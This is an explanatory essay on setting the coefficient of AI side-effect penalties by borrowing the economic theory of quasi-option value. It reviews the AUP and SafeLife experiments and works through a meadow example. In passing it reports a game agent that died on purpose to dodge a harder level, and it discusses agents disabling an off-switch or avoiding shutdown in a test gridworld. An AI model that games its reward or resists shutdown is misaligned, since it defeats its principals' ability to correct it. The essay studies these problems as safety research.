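# Setting the strength of option-preservation penalties from expected learning and discounting

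## Irreversible actions, later learning and impact penalties

A robot has to carry a box across a room as quickly as it can. A vase stands on the shortest path and will break if the robot walks into it, while going around takes slightly longer. The robot's principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, didn't mention the vase when they set the task. They may not care about it, but they may also decide next week that they want flowers in it. If the robot has broken it by then, no new instruction will bring it back. Breaking the vase is an irreversible action, one whose effects are impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo.

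AI safety researchers have proposed penalizing agents for irreversible actions. The strength of such an impact penalty depends on a penalty coefficient, which designers usually set by trial and error. Since the 1970s, environmental economists have worked on the closely related problem of how much it is worth to keep an option open when one expects to know more later. In their theory, the value depends on how soon the knowledge arrives and how heavily the decision maker discounts the future. If the two problems are close enough, a designer can derive the coefficient instead of guessing it.

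### Rewards that may be wrong

Most work on impact penalties concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Reward is a number the agent receives at each step. The designers write a reward function that assigns this number to each situation or action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

Training favours the policy that collects the most reward in total, with late rewards counting for less than early ones. The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.90 after ten steps, 0.37 after a hundred and less than 0.01 after five hundred. The natural reading of γ is impatience, but it can also be read as the chance of surviving each step. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau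 and colleagues, 2020) takes 1 − γ to be the probability that the current task ends at any given step.

Suppose the designers of the box robot give it a reward of 1 for delivery and nothing else. Discounting makes a faster delivery score higher, and the vase has no weight, so the optimal policy is the faster one that breaks the vase. This reward function is misspecified, meaning that it differs from what the principals want. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) cites stranger cases from earlier work, including an agent that died on purpose in a video game to avoid a level where points were harder to score. The paper attributes such errors to lack of time, human error and lack of knowledge about which states of the world are better than others. Careful drafting helps with the first two but much less with the third, since the principals may not yet know what they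 want.

Designers can, however, change the reward function once they see what it leads to. Turner and colleagues therefore describe specification as a game played in rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent computes and follows the best policy for it, and the designers correct the function after seeing how the agent behaves. The agent should do well over the whole game, not just in one round. In their terms, it should minimise regret, the shortfall against what an agent with the correct reward function would have achieved.

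Their example is a robotic assistant in a factory. A faulty reward might send it to the wrong place, which one correction can fix with only some time lost. The same fault might lead it to break an expensive machine, and correcting the reward function, even immediately, would not bring the machine back. From here on, a correction is any information about what the agent's principals actually want, whether it comes as a rewritten reward function, a changed instruction or the result of a review. A correction is useful only to the extent that the agent can still act on it. The example also includes injured workers, who are a somewhat different case because an injury is a harm even if no correction ever comes, whereas the argument against closing off an option for an unknown later purpose depends on someone eventually learning that purpose.

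Three years later, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) turned the exchange into a precise model with a single correction in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. The agent starts with a distribution over possible true objectives, and at some random step the human fully reveals the right one. Until then the agent has no way to learn more. The model also fits situations unrelated to side effects, such as an Uber driver without a passenger waiting within reach of many likely customers, or a restaurant preparing for a range of orders before anyone has sat down. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that having the human reveal everything at once is a simplification. The model does make explicit the chance of a correction at each step, which the earlier description left vague.

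### What an impact penalty does

A safeguard that forbids an agent from ever doing anything irreversible would also block some actions its principals want. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this by comparing the vase with an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but the robot can reach its goal without breaking the vase, while nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. The rule would therefore prevent the robot from making an omelette even if its principals wanted one.

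An impact penalty is more flexible. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward when the agent changes what can still be achieved afterwards. Computing it requires a baseline to compare the action's effects with (for example, what would have happened had the agent done nothing at this step) and a measure of how far the action has moved things from that baseline. A penalty coefficient, which most papers write as λ and some as β, multiplies this measure. At zero there is no penalty, and at a very high value the agent does next to nothing.

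The coefficient is an exchange rate between reward and lost options. In an invented example, going round the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.05 and breaking it scores 0.1 on the measure of lost options, while the omelette earns a reward of 1 and breaking the eggs scores 0.2. Any coefficient above 0.5 protects the vase and any coefficient below 5 permits the omelette, so a designer who tests only these two cases would accept any value between 0.5 and 5. But if a shortcut gains 0.3 in reward and scores 0.1 on lost options, the agent takes it with a coefficient of 1 and not with a coefficient of 4. Testing on easy cases cannot help the designer choose between these coefficients, because both protect the vase and permit the omelette.

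The measure has to be graded for this to work. An early approach rewarded the agent for being able to return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that this penalizes breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire equally, since either one rules out a return. Once the task requires one irreversible step, this approach gives the agent no reason to avoid any others.

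Three graded designs recur in the literature and in what follows. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper, compares acting with doing nothing at each step and penalizes the agent for the difference in how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Each goal is expressed as an auxiliary reward, a reward function used only for this measurement. Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes the agent for making states of the environment harder to reach, averaging the losses over all possible states and ignoring gains. The future-task reward, from the 2020 paper, instead gives the agent a bonus for how well it could carry out an unknown next task from the state in which it leaves the world. A filter removes tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

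AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses so that designers can keep correcting the agent over repeated exchanges. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps more of its abilities than one that does not, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalize avoiding shutdown, even though designers can no longer correct the agent.

None of the three requires the designers to specify the correct goal. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that protects many arbitrary goals will often protect the unknown correct one too, because spilled paint hinders every objective that involves a clean floor, and a damaged machine hinders every product made on it. This is an empirical claim about how goals are related, and their support for it comes from very small simulated worlds, in which a handful of randomly generated goals was enough.

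### Why an option is worth more to someone who expects to learn

The economics literature credits two 1974 papers with the idea that uncertainty can weigh against an irreversible action. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers its net benefit in certain important cases. The typical case is a developer deciding whether to clear a tract of wilderness, when clearing is irreversible and the wilderness's value is uncertain but will become better known over time. Claude Henry's *Investment Decision under Uncertainty* made a similar argument about investment.

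Suppose the vase is too heavy to move and the robot crosses the room many times a day, so breaking it would shorten every later trip. The owner is away and probably does not care about it. A planner that expects to learn nothing more must decide on the current odds, and may well conclude that the shorter trips are worth more than the vase. Now suppose the owner will return in a week and say whether she wants it. If the robot waits, she can still have the vase if she wants it, and otherwise the robot can clear the path then, having lost a week of shorter trips. The unbroken vase is now more valuable, although the odds that she wants it are the same, because the robot's later decision can depend on her answer.

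Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option value for the additional value of not acting irreversibly now that comes from being able to use later information. The "quasi" distinguished it from an older notion of option value, which derives from people's dislike of risk (Graham-Tomasi 1993, *Quasi-Option Value*). Arrow and Fisher assumed no such dislike, so their argument applies unchanged to artificial agents, which normally maximise an expected total and have no aversion to risk as such.

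Graham-Tomasi argues that someone in a position that is costly to leave can do little in response to a change of belief. Inflexibility therefore reduces the value of future information, and the better that information promises to be, the more reason there is to stay flexible. Applying this to tropical rainforest, he argues that the prospect of better research on what forests are worth should lead to more conservation now, even though the research may find them less valuable than people believe. A conserved forest can still be logged if the research finds it less valuable, but once it has been logged, a finding that it was more valuable comes too late to act on.

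Quasi-option value is zero when nobody will learn anything. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Even when quasi-option value is positive, going ahead at once can still be the right decision if the immediate gains are large enough. Arrow and Fisher had never denied this, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to correct the belief that a positive value always rules out going ahead.

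A more serious limit is that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever one does. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with cases in which one can learn only by developing, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. In such cases, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for some development. They thought these cases were less common in environmental decisions, where the uncertainty is usually about the value of undeveloped land, which biologists can study without clearing it.

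For artificial agents, it is less clear whether learning usually depends on what the agent does. In the 2022 model by Turner and colleagues, the timing of the correction does not depend on the agent's actions, which is Arrow and Fisher's assumption. In the 2019 description, the designers correct the agent after observing mistakes, so an agent that never did anything questionable might never be corrected. Much probably depends on whether small, reversible mistakes are enough to prompt a correction. If they are, an agent can keep its options open and still learn.

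### The penalty as a tax, and the question of its size

The most useful link between the two literatures is Fisher and Hanemann's "shadow tax" on development. They show that a planner that ignores the possibility of further information and plans on present expectations systematically understates the advantage of preservation. A tax on development equal to the quasi-option value leads this planner to the right decision without changing how it plans.

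An agent trained on a fixed reward function is a learning-blind planner. Its training doesn't represent the possibility that the function will change, so it places no value on being able to respond if it does. An impact penalty can then serve as the shadow tax, charging the agent for closing off options so that it acts more like a planner that expects to learn. An agent that planned for its own correction would not need the penalty. The OECD chapter quotes environmental economists who similarly argue that human planners who already make sequential decisions optimally have no reason to calculate quasi-option value, because they already know the best decision.

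If the penalty is such a tax, its size is not arbitrary. It should be high when a correction is likely soon and would make a large difference, and low when the correction is remote, because a better decision far in the future is worth little today. With γ at 0.99, the benefit of a correction keeps nine tenths of its value if it is ten steps away, but less than a hundredth if it is five hundred steps away. The vase and the doubt about whether its owner wants it are the same in both cases. Turner and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their 2022 model, in which the balance between present reward and the ability to pursue other goals depends on the chance of a correction at each step. As the expected time until correction grows without limit, the agent can do no better than pursue its current best estimate of the reward.

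The coefficients in use do not vary in this way. The 2019 AUP paper treats λ as a constant and loosely suggests that it reflects how strongly the designer suspects the reward function is wrong. The penalty should partly reflect that suspicion, but a designer can be quite sure that a reward function is faulty and have no idea when anyone will fix it. The future-task method comes closer because its bonus includes the factor 1 − γ, the chance that the present task ends and another begins. Its β is still a separate constant for the importance of future tasks relative to the current one, and Krakovna and colleagues set it to the highest value at which the agent still completes its task.

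Two designers may well use the same penalty coefficient λ even if one's agent is reviewed every ten steps and the other's every five hundred. If the economic account is right, at most one of them has the correct value. The question is what λ should be, given an expected speed of learning and a discount factor, and how much is lost by holding it constant when either changes.

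## How the coefficient is chosen now, and how much results depend on it

Designers currently choose the coefficient by watching what the agent does and adjusting the number until the behaviour looks acceptable. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015; cited in later papers as 2017) gives an early description of this procedure and is unusually candid about its weaknesses. It proposes giving a powerful AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u scores performance on a task such as filtering spam, R measures how far the world has moved from one in which nobody ever switched the AI on, and μ is a free scaling factor. The paper bounds u but not R, so that no gain on the task can outweigh an enormous impact.

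To set μ, a designer could start with a value so large that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein didn't think this was safe. The designer has little idea how fast to lower μ, and after a million steps at which the AI does nothing, the next could skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. There may also be no safe range. If people notice that the AI has done anything, the news could affect economic policy or later AI development, and an AI that foresees this must either do nothing or accept a large impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the designer may misjudge where the safe range ends, since the AI may foresee long-term effects of its actions that the designer doesn't.

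Later methods also left the penalty coefficient β as a free parameter. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues ran a grid search for each penalty in each test environment to find the β with the highest average performance. For the future-task method, Krakovna and colleagues looked for the highest β among 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1000 at which the agent earned the full reward for the current task, or 90% of it if the agent only approximated the future-task reward.

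This rule conflicts with β's supposed meaning as the importance of future tasks, because the search finds the largest bonus for them at which the agent still does its current task. If the designers doubled the reward for the current task, the search would pick a β roughly twice as high, as far as the coarse grid allowed, although future tasks would be no more important. Neighbouring grid values also differ by a factor of about three, so the chosen β may be well below the point at which the agent gives up on its task.

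### The AUP gridworlds

More can be learned from the 2019 AUP experiments, in which Turner and colleagues varied the coefficient, the discount factor and the number of auxiliary rewards one at a time. Their agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

for taking action a in state s. The penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in attainable value over all the auxiliary rewards, and the scale is the total value the agent could attain after doing nothing. An action that costs the agent a tenth of its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal therefore costs it λ/10 in reward.

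The tests took place in five very small grid environments, each built around one kind of mistake:

- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it.
- In Damage, it can bump into a person pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it can disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- In Offset, it earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the mistake is to put the vase back afterwards.
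- In Interference, it can block a pallet that is on its way to a person.

Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it made the mistake, the experimenters deducted 2 from its score, but the agent did not observe this deduction. The default settings were λ = 0.67, γ = 0.996 and 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards.

Above λ = 1, the agent never reached the goal in any environment that has one. This is because reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so the formula treats finishing as a total loss of ability, whether or not it does any harm. The penalty divided by the scale is then 1, and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. That reward is 0.33 at the default setting and negative above λ = 1.

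When λ was small, the agent began to cause side effects in Options. The threshold depends on how much the agent gains from the shortcut. In an invented example, pushing the crate into the corner gets the agent to the goal in five steps, and going around takes seven. With γ at 0.996, the shortcut raises the discounted value of the goal by less than 1%. If we ignore the minor penalties for ordinary moves, a coefficient of 0.67 deters the agent whenever the push reduces its ability to pursue other goals by more than about 0.4%. At a coefficient of 0.1, the push has to reduce that ability by about 7%, and at 0.01 by about 78%. The default works in these environments partly because the agent gains so little from harmful shortcuts. A shortcut that saved much more time would need a higher coefficient, but the 1 − λ effect means λ can't be raised much further.

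The discount factor γ also mattered, mostly through its effect on the penalty. At low values of γ the agent incurred a substantial penalty just for moving, because what it could achieve on the auxiliary goals depended heavily on its position. For example, if an auxiliary goal rewards the agent for every step it spends on a particular square, moving one step away instead of standing still lowers the value it can attain on that goal by a fraction 1 − γ. This is 0.4% at γ = 0.996 but 10% at γ = 0.9, where five such steps at λ = 0.67 would cancel the whole 0.33 reward for finishing. Lowering γ without changing λ therefore makes the penalty heavier. In Options the best value was about 0.996. Performance fell again as γ approached 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

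The simplest version of AUP, which learns from experience without a model of the environment, failed the Correction test. It compares acting with doing nothing over a single step, but shutdown is still a step away when the agent decides whether to disable the switch. Turner and colleagues show that, with a single auxiliary reward for staying switched on, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1 before scaling. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the default γ. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, presumably because finishing then had negative value and the agent had no reason to stay on. AUP agents that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five tests at the default λ of 0.67.

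In the same comparison, relative reachability failed Correction and Offset. It ran with a λ of 0.2, to match earlier results, so the two methods were compared at different coefficients. The difference probably didn't matter here, because Turner and colleagues trace both failures to the design of the method, which uses a penalty that ignores gains in ability and a baseline in which the agent never acts.

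### SafeLife

The gridworlds have at most dozens of states and one possible mistake each. SafeLife, a benchmark for side effects introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), is much larger. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns of live cells in marked places or for removing unwanted red ones. Green patterns earn it nothing, but they are fragile, and a careless agent will destroy them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

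Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty that subtracted λ for every cell that differed from its starting state and added it back if the agent restored the cell. This penalty is cruder than AUP, and its λ is in different units. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 fixed levels. The table gives task completion, then damage to green patterns, each as a fraction of its maximum.

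| Penalty λ | Creating, no spawners | Removing, no spawners | Creating, with spawners | Removing, with spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.10 | not reported | not reported |

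On levels without spawners, Wainwright and Eckersley consider a coefficient of 1.0 a good trade-off, though they call the safety performance "still quite poor". At 1.5, the agents complete much less of the task. On levels with spawners, 1.0 is far too high for the removal task, where completion falls from 0.76 to 0.29. Even 0.5 does more harm than the table shows. At that setting, agents removing patterns near spawners took 988 steps on average, compared with 131 without a penalty, and the levels end at about 1,000 steps.

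At a coefficient of 0.5, the penalty also raised disruption of the yellow patterns in the removal task from 0.09 to 0.91, because an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to destroy whatever the spawners produce. Raising the coefficient strengthens a penalty's harmful incentives as well as its useful ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a related problem for penalties that compare acting with doing nothing. Where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, the agent does nothing unless λ is small, and a small λ may not prevent the side effects that matter.

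In the navigation task, where the agent only has to find the exit, the effect was more extreme. Agents reached the exit 64% of the time without a penalty and 6.7% of the time with λ at 0.1, and the penalty did not reduce damage to green patterns.

These figures are noisy. The standard deviations across plays are often as large as the differences between neighbouring rows, and for the tasks without spawners, each distribution comes from a single trained agent. The small recoveries between 1.5 and 2.0 are probably due to chance, but the collapses on the levels with spawners are much too large to be.

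A later sweep in Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated report on the site of a company that makes tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, shows more precisely where the change happens. It covers pattern creation, pattern removal and navigation. In pattern removal, the exact coefficient hardly mattered while it was small. Performance dropped quickly at around 0.35, and at slightly higher values side effects fell to nearly zero because the agent had given up on the task. Between those points, both performance and safety were poor. Armstrong and Levinstein worried about this kind of sudden jump, although here the agent goes from careless to idle. In the 2019 table, the drop on the removal task with spawners comes somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0, so the threshold doesn't seem to carry over from one training set-up to another.

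For navigation, the report covers a sweep over both the coefficient λ and the discount factor γ. λ mattered much more to the overall score than γ, which had only a weak effect. The agents did not reliably learn, at any setting, to walk through the robust yellow patterns and leave the fragile green ones alone.

The report also scores agents by taking 75 times the reward, adding up to 25 for speed, and subtracting 200 times the side effects. An agent that does nothing gets zero, and every agent in the pattern-creation sweep scored below that. Applying this formula to the 2019 table, counting only green patterns, suggests how much the best coefficient varies between tasks when the weight on side effects stays the same. For removal without spawners, the best of the five values is 1.0, which scores about 36. For removal with spawners, having no penalty is best and scores about 23, while a coefficient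 of 1.0 scores about 2. This assumes that the two sources measure reward and side effects on the same scale, which seems likely but isn't certain.

### AUP at a larger scale

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies AUP to SafeLife. Its formula drops the scale and averages over the auxiliary rewards instead, so its λ isn't comparable with the 0.67 used in the gridworlds. The paper uses a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration, and raises λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during training.

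The coefficient starts low and increases gradually so that the agent can learn the task first. According to the appendix of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, an agent that meets a large penalty early doesn't have time to adapt its policy and falls back on doing nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley had also raised their penalties gradually. In these experiments, the coefficient changes with the agent's progress in training, regardless of when anyone might revise the agent's goals.

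Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested four final values of the coefficient on the easiest pattern-creation task. An agent that disturbs no green cells has a side-effect score of zero, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4.

| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

A coefficient of 0.1 cuts side effects by almost half and reward by less than 2%. Above 0.1, reward and side effects fall in similar proportions. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts reward by 61% and side effects by 55%, which looks as if the agent is doing less of everything rather than doing the same work more carefully. The default of 0.1 is the lowest value in the sweep, so a smaller coefficient might have done as well or better.

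They tuned the settings on this one task and then used them on three others. After training, side effects were 28% of the unpenalized agent's on the task used for tuning, 39% on pattern creation with spawners, 63% on a harder pattern-creation task and about 75% on pattern removal. The tasks differ in other ways, so the coefficient can't account for all of this variation, but the same λ gave very different amounts of protection. The paper also tests a variant of AUP whose auxiliary reward is a random projection of the screen, with a coefficient of 0.001, a hundredth of the main version's final value. A comparison agent with the simple starting-state penalty used a coefficient of 1, as Wainwright and Eckersley recommended, and usually earned no reward on the level type with spawners.

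### What nobody varied

In all of these experiments, small changes in the coefficient can turn an agent that ignores side effects into one that ignores its task. The experiments don't show how to set the coefficient for a given speed of learning, because the experimenters never varied the timing of a correction.

The Correction gridworld comes closest, at least in name, to testing an agent that learns what its principals want. Unless the agent disables the switch, however, shutdown always comes at the same time and ends the episode without giving the agent any such information. The 2019 paper presents reward design as a game of many rounds, but its experiments cover only one round and use side effects as a proxy for what would go wrong later. In SafeLife, the agent never gets feedback on whether the green patterns were worth keeping.

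The scoring hides the gap because it gives side effects a fixed weight. Deducting 2 for a side effect amounts to assuming that the principal will always turn out to care about the damage, and will care about it twice as much as about the task. The weight of 200 in the SafeLife score amounts to the same kind of assumption. Under such a score, the best coefficient is whatever stops the damage without stopping the work, and it would be the same whether the principal was due back in ten steps or five hundred. If the economic account is right, the weight should depend on when the principal is due back.

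The weak effect of γ in navigation doesn't contradict the economic account either. In those experiments, γ governed how far ahead the agent looked for the exit, and nothing it preserved would be useful to it later. The experimenters also chose their discount factors to make training work. Wainwright and Eckersley chose 0.97 because higher values made agents give equal weight to creating a pattern and to accidentally destroying it later, which discouraged them from creating any. Turner and colleagues used 0.996 in the gridworlds, the value at which their agent did best in Options. A correction a hundred steps away keeps about two thirds of its value at 0.996 but about a twentieth at 0.97.

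An experiment could address the question by revealing the true reward to the agent with a known probability at each step, then letting the agent continue under that reward. The experimenters could vary this probability and the discount factor and record which λ yields the most true reward over the whole run.

### Looking for a published rule

A single query of one preprint archive found no rule that derives the coefficient from expected learning. The query returned five papers on side effects, so a rule may well exist in journals or in work that uses other terms.

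Two of the five papers, relative reachability and the SafeLife version of AUP, fit their coefficients by experiment. Lindner and colleagues' review treats λ as a global scale that sets the tradeoff between the specified reward and the penalty. The most recent paper, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), compares each action with doing nothing at that step and penalizes the average loss over a set of value functions, much as the methods of 2018 and 2019 did.

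The remaining paper, *Be Considerate* (2021), interprets its coefficient in the most economic terms. Its agent receives extra reward for leaving the world in a state from which others can still carry out some option, and a parameter sets the weight of that reward. If the weight on the agent's own task is fixed, the parameter acts as a "budget", the amount of negative reward the agent will accept to keep the option available. This puts a value on an open option, as the coefficient needs to do. However, the interpretation leaves out the discount factor, and the paper offers it as a way to understand the parameter, not to calculate it.

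Naiff and Goel draw on the economic theory of investment, in which people maximise expected return within a tolerable amount of risk, to balance value against impact. They suggest ruling out any action if an alternative offers more value with the same impact. This would narrow the choice, but a designer would still have to decide how much impact to accept for a given gain in value.

The closest thing to a rule for choosing the coefficient is still Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's 2022 model of a single correction. It came out after the AUP and SafeLife papers, which tested a range of coefficients.

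## Step one: what it is worth to wait for information

Economists usually calculate quasi-option value in a two-period model. Arrow and Fisher built one version and Henry another, and Michael Hanemann later restated both in simpler notation. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) applies Hanemann's version to a tract of wild land that a planner can develop now, develop next period or leave alone.

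In the model, development is irreversible. The planner knows the land's yield this period but not next period's. She may learn next period's yield before her second decision, and what she learns doesn't depend on whether she has developed. Yields rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best plan is always to develop all of the land or none of it. Fisher and Hanemann compare a planner who learns next period's yield before that period begins with one who learns it too late to use.

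### A meadow and a research team

In this invented example, a company owns a meadow. If it builds on the meadow, it earns 6 in each period. If it leaves the meadow alone, a research team pays it 5 this period to study a rare plant there. With probability 0.4, the plant turns out to be useful and the untouched meadow will earn the company 12 next period. Otherwise the untouched meadow will earn nothing next period. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

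Building now is worth 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4.

Suppose the team will publish its results only after the company makes its second decision. The company must then choose next period's use knowing only the odds. An untouched meadow would be worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 on average, less than the 6 from building, so a company that waited would build next period whatever the truth about the plant. Waiting is therefore worth 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4. The company does better to build now, because waiting loses 1 and doesn't change its second decision.

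Now suppose the team reports in time. With probability 0.4 the company keeps the meadow and earns 12, and with probability 0.6 it builds and earns 6. The average is 8.4, so waiting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 8.4 = 12.56. This is more than 11.4, so the company should wait.

The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 12.56 − 10.4 = 2.16. The 5 that the research team pays now appears in both and cancels out. If x is what the preserved land yields next period and y is what the developed land yields, this leaves

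quasi-option value = γ × ( E[max(x, y)] − max(E[x], E[y]) )

where E stands for the expected value. The first term in the brackets is the expected value of the best later choice, here 8.4. The second is the value of the best choice on expectations, here 6. Their difference, 2.4, is the gain from learning, and discounting it by one period gives 2.16. It can't be negative, because someone who picks the better option in every case does at least as well on average as someone who picks the same option every time.

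A shorter calculation gives the same number. News is worth something only if it changes what the company does. Without news, a company that waited would build next period, and only news that the plant is useful would change this. That news has probability 0.4 and makes the company better off by 12 − 6 = 6, so the quasi-option value is 0.9 × 0.4 × 6 = 2.16. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, also describes this value as the expected present value of the loss in the cases where the planner would reverse the development if she could.

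The value of waiting therefore depends on how uncertain it is whether the plant is useful. The table varies the probability that it is useful and keeps everything else as before, so building now is worth 11.4 in every row.

| Probability that the plant is useful | Waiting, without learning | Waiting, with learning | Quasi-option value | Choice without learning | Choice with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
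| 0 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0 | build | build |
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 10.94 | 0.54 | build | build |
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 11.48 | 1.08 | build | wait |
| 0.4 | 10.4 | 12.56 | 2.16 | build | wait |
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 13.1 | 2.7 | build | wait |
| 0.8 | 13.64 | 14.72 | 1.08 | wait | wait |
| 1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 0 | wait | wait |

The quasi-option value is highest at 0.5, where the company is least sure which use of the meadow is better, and zero at both ends, where it has nothing to learn. At 0.1 the value is positive but too small to change the decision. At 0.8 the company waits even if it expects to learn nothing, because keeping the meadow is already the better choice.

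Fisher and Hanemann work out a larger case, which they call partly realistic and partly hypothetical. A wild relative of corn grows in a remote mountain area of Mexico, and breeders might use it to develop a perennial crop. They assume a 25% chance that preserving the area brings any benefit, with a best case of $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing it pays off, with a best case of $7 billion. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Although the odds strongly favor development, the option value is still $0.328 billion. In their example, the area should be developed only if development is worth at least that much more than preservation in the current period. A planner who ignored the chance of learning more would develop for any current advantage.

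### Charging a planner that doesn't expect news

An agent trained on a fixed reward function is in the same position as the company that expects no report. Suppose the agent manages the meadow, and its reward function gives it 6 for each period the land is built on, 5 for leaving it alone this period and 4.8, the average, for leaving it alone next period. Training optimizes for the highest discounted total, which favors building now (11.4) over waiting (10.4).

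Control theorists call this an open-loop decision with feedback. The planner decides now as if no news were coming, but can revise the plan if news arrives. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) notes that the ability to revise does not change the first decision.

If the agent is charged 2.16 for building, building is worth 11.4 − 2.16 = 9.24 to it. Waiting is still worth 10.4, so it waits. Its margin in favour of waiting is 1.16, the same as for a company that expects the report (12.56 − 11.4). In general, if D is the value of building now, B the value of waiting without learning and L the value of waiting with learning, the charge is L − B. The agent's margin in favour of waiting is then B − (D − (L − B)) = L − D, the same as for a planner that expects to learn.

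Any charge above 1 would have made the agent wait in this example, but a charge of 2.16 also leads to the right choice when building pays something other than 6 this period. If building paid 7 now and 6 later, it would be worth 12.4, and the company should still wait for the report, but a charge of 1.5 would be too low to stop the agent from building. If building paid 7.5 now, it would be worth 12.9, and the company should go ahead, but a charge of 3 would stop the agent. With a charge of 2.16, the agent waits in the first case and builds in the second, because it builds only when the payoff this period is above 7.16, which is 2.16 more than the research team pays.

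The designers may also have forgotten the plant, so the reward function gives 0 instead of 4.8 for an untouched meadow next period. This doesn't change the agent's calculation, because it plans to build next period either way. The charge should still be 2.16, but the designers can't calculate it from the reward function, which contains neither the 0.4 nor the 12. They have to estimate both from what they think their principals might turn out to want.

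So far the agent has built on the whole meadow or none of it. When each further piece of land yields less than the one before, the best amount can lie in between, and the total value of learning is no longer the right charge. Graham-Tomasi suggests using "quasi-option value" for the total and "quasi-option tax" for the charge per unit. He sets the tax equal to the expected present loss from having developed one more unit, counting only the outcomes in which the planner would want that unit back. A planner who ignores future learning but pays this tax on each unit develops the same amount as one who expects to learn, and never more than she would without the tax. The distinction is easy to miss in the all-or-nothing model, where the whole tract is a single unit, but it matters for agents that can do varying amounts of irreversible damage. For example, a robot clearing a storeroom of twenty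 old crates needs a charge for each crate.

### What the report itself is worth

The company could also ask how much it should pay the team to report in time. Fisher and Hanemann calculate this value of information by comparing the best the planner can do with and without the news. With the report, the company waits and gets 12.56. Without it, the company would build now and get 11.4. The report is therefore worth 1.16, not 2.16.

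Quasi-option value can be larger than the value of information because it assumes the company waits. It measures how much the news adds once the company has left the meadow alone, whereas the value of information allows for the company building at once if no news is coming. Fisher and Hanemann therefore call quasi-option value a conditional value of information and show that it is always at least as large as the unconditional one. The two are equal when the company would wait whether or not news was coming. When it would build in either case, the news is worth nothing to it, but the quasi-option value can still be positive.

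Hanemann's own article from the same year, *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), describes the option value as "distinct from but bounded by the value of information". The paper with Fisher makes clear that the value of information is a lower limit, though the phrase alone could suggest an upper one. In the notation above, the value of information is max(L, D) − max(B, D). Being free to build now helps a planner without news at least as much as one with news, so it can narrow the gap between them but not widen it. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions need modifying when the planner can choose any level of development, the case Graham-Tomasi worked on.

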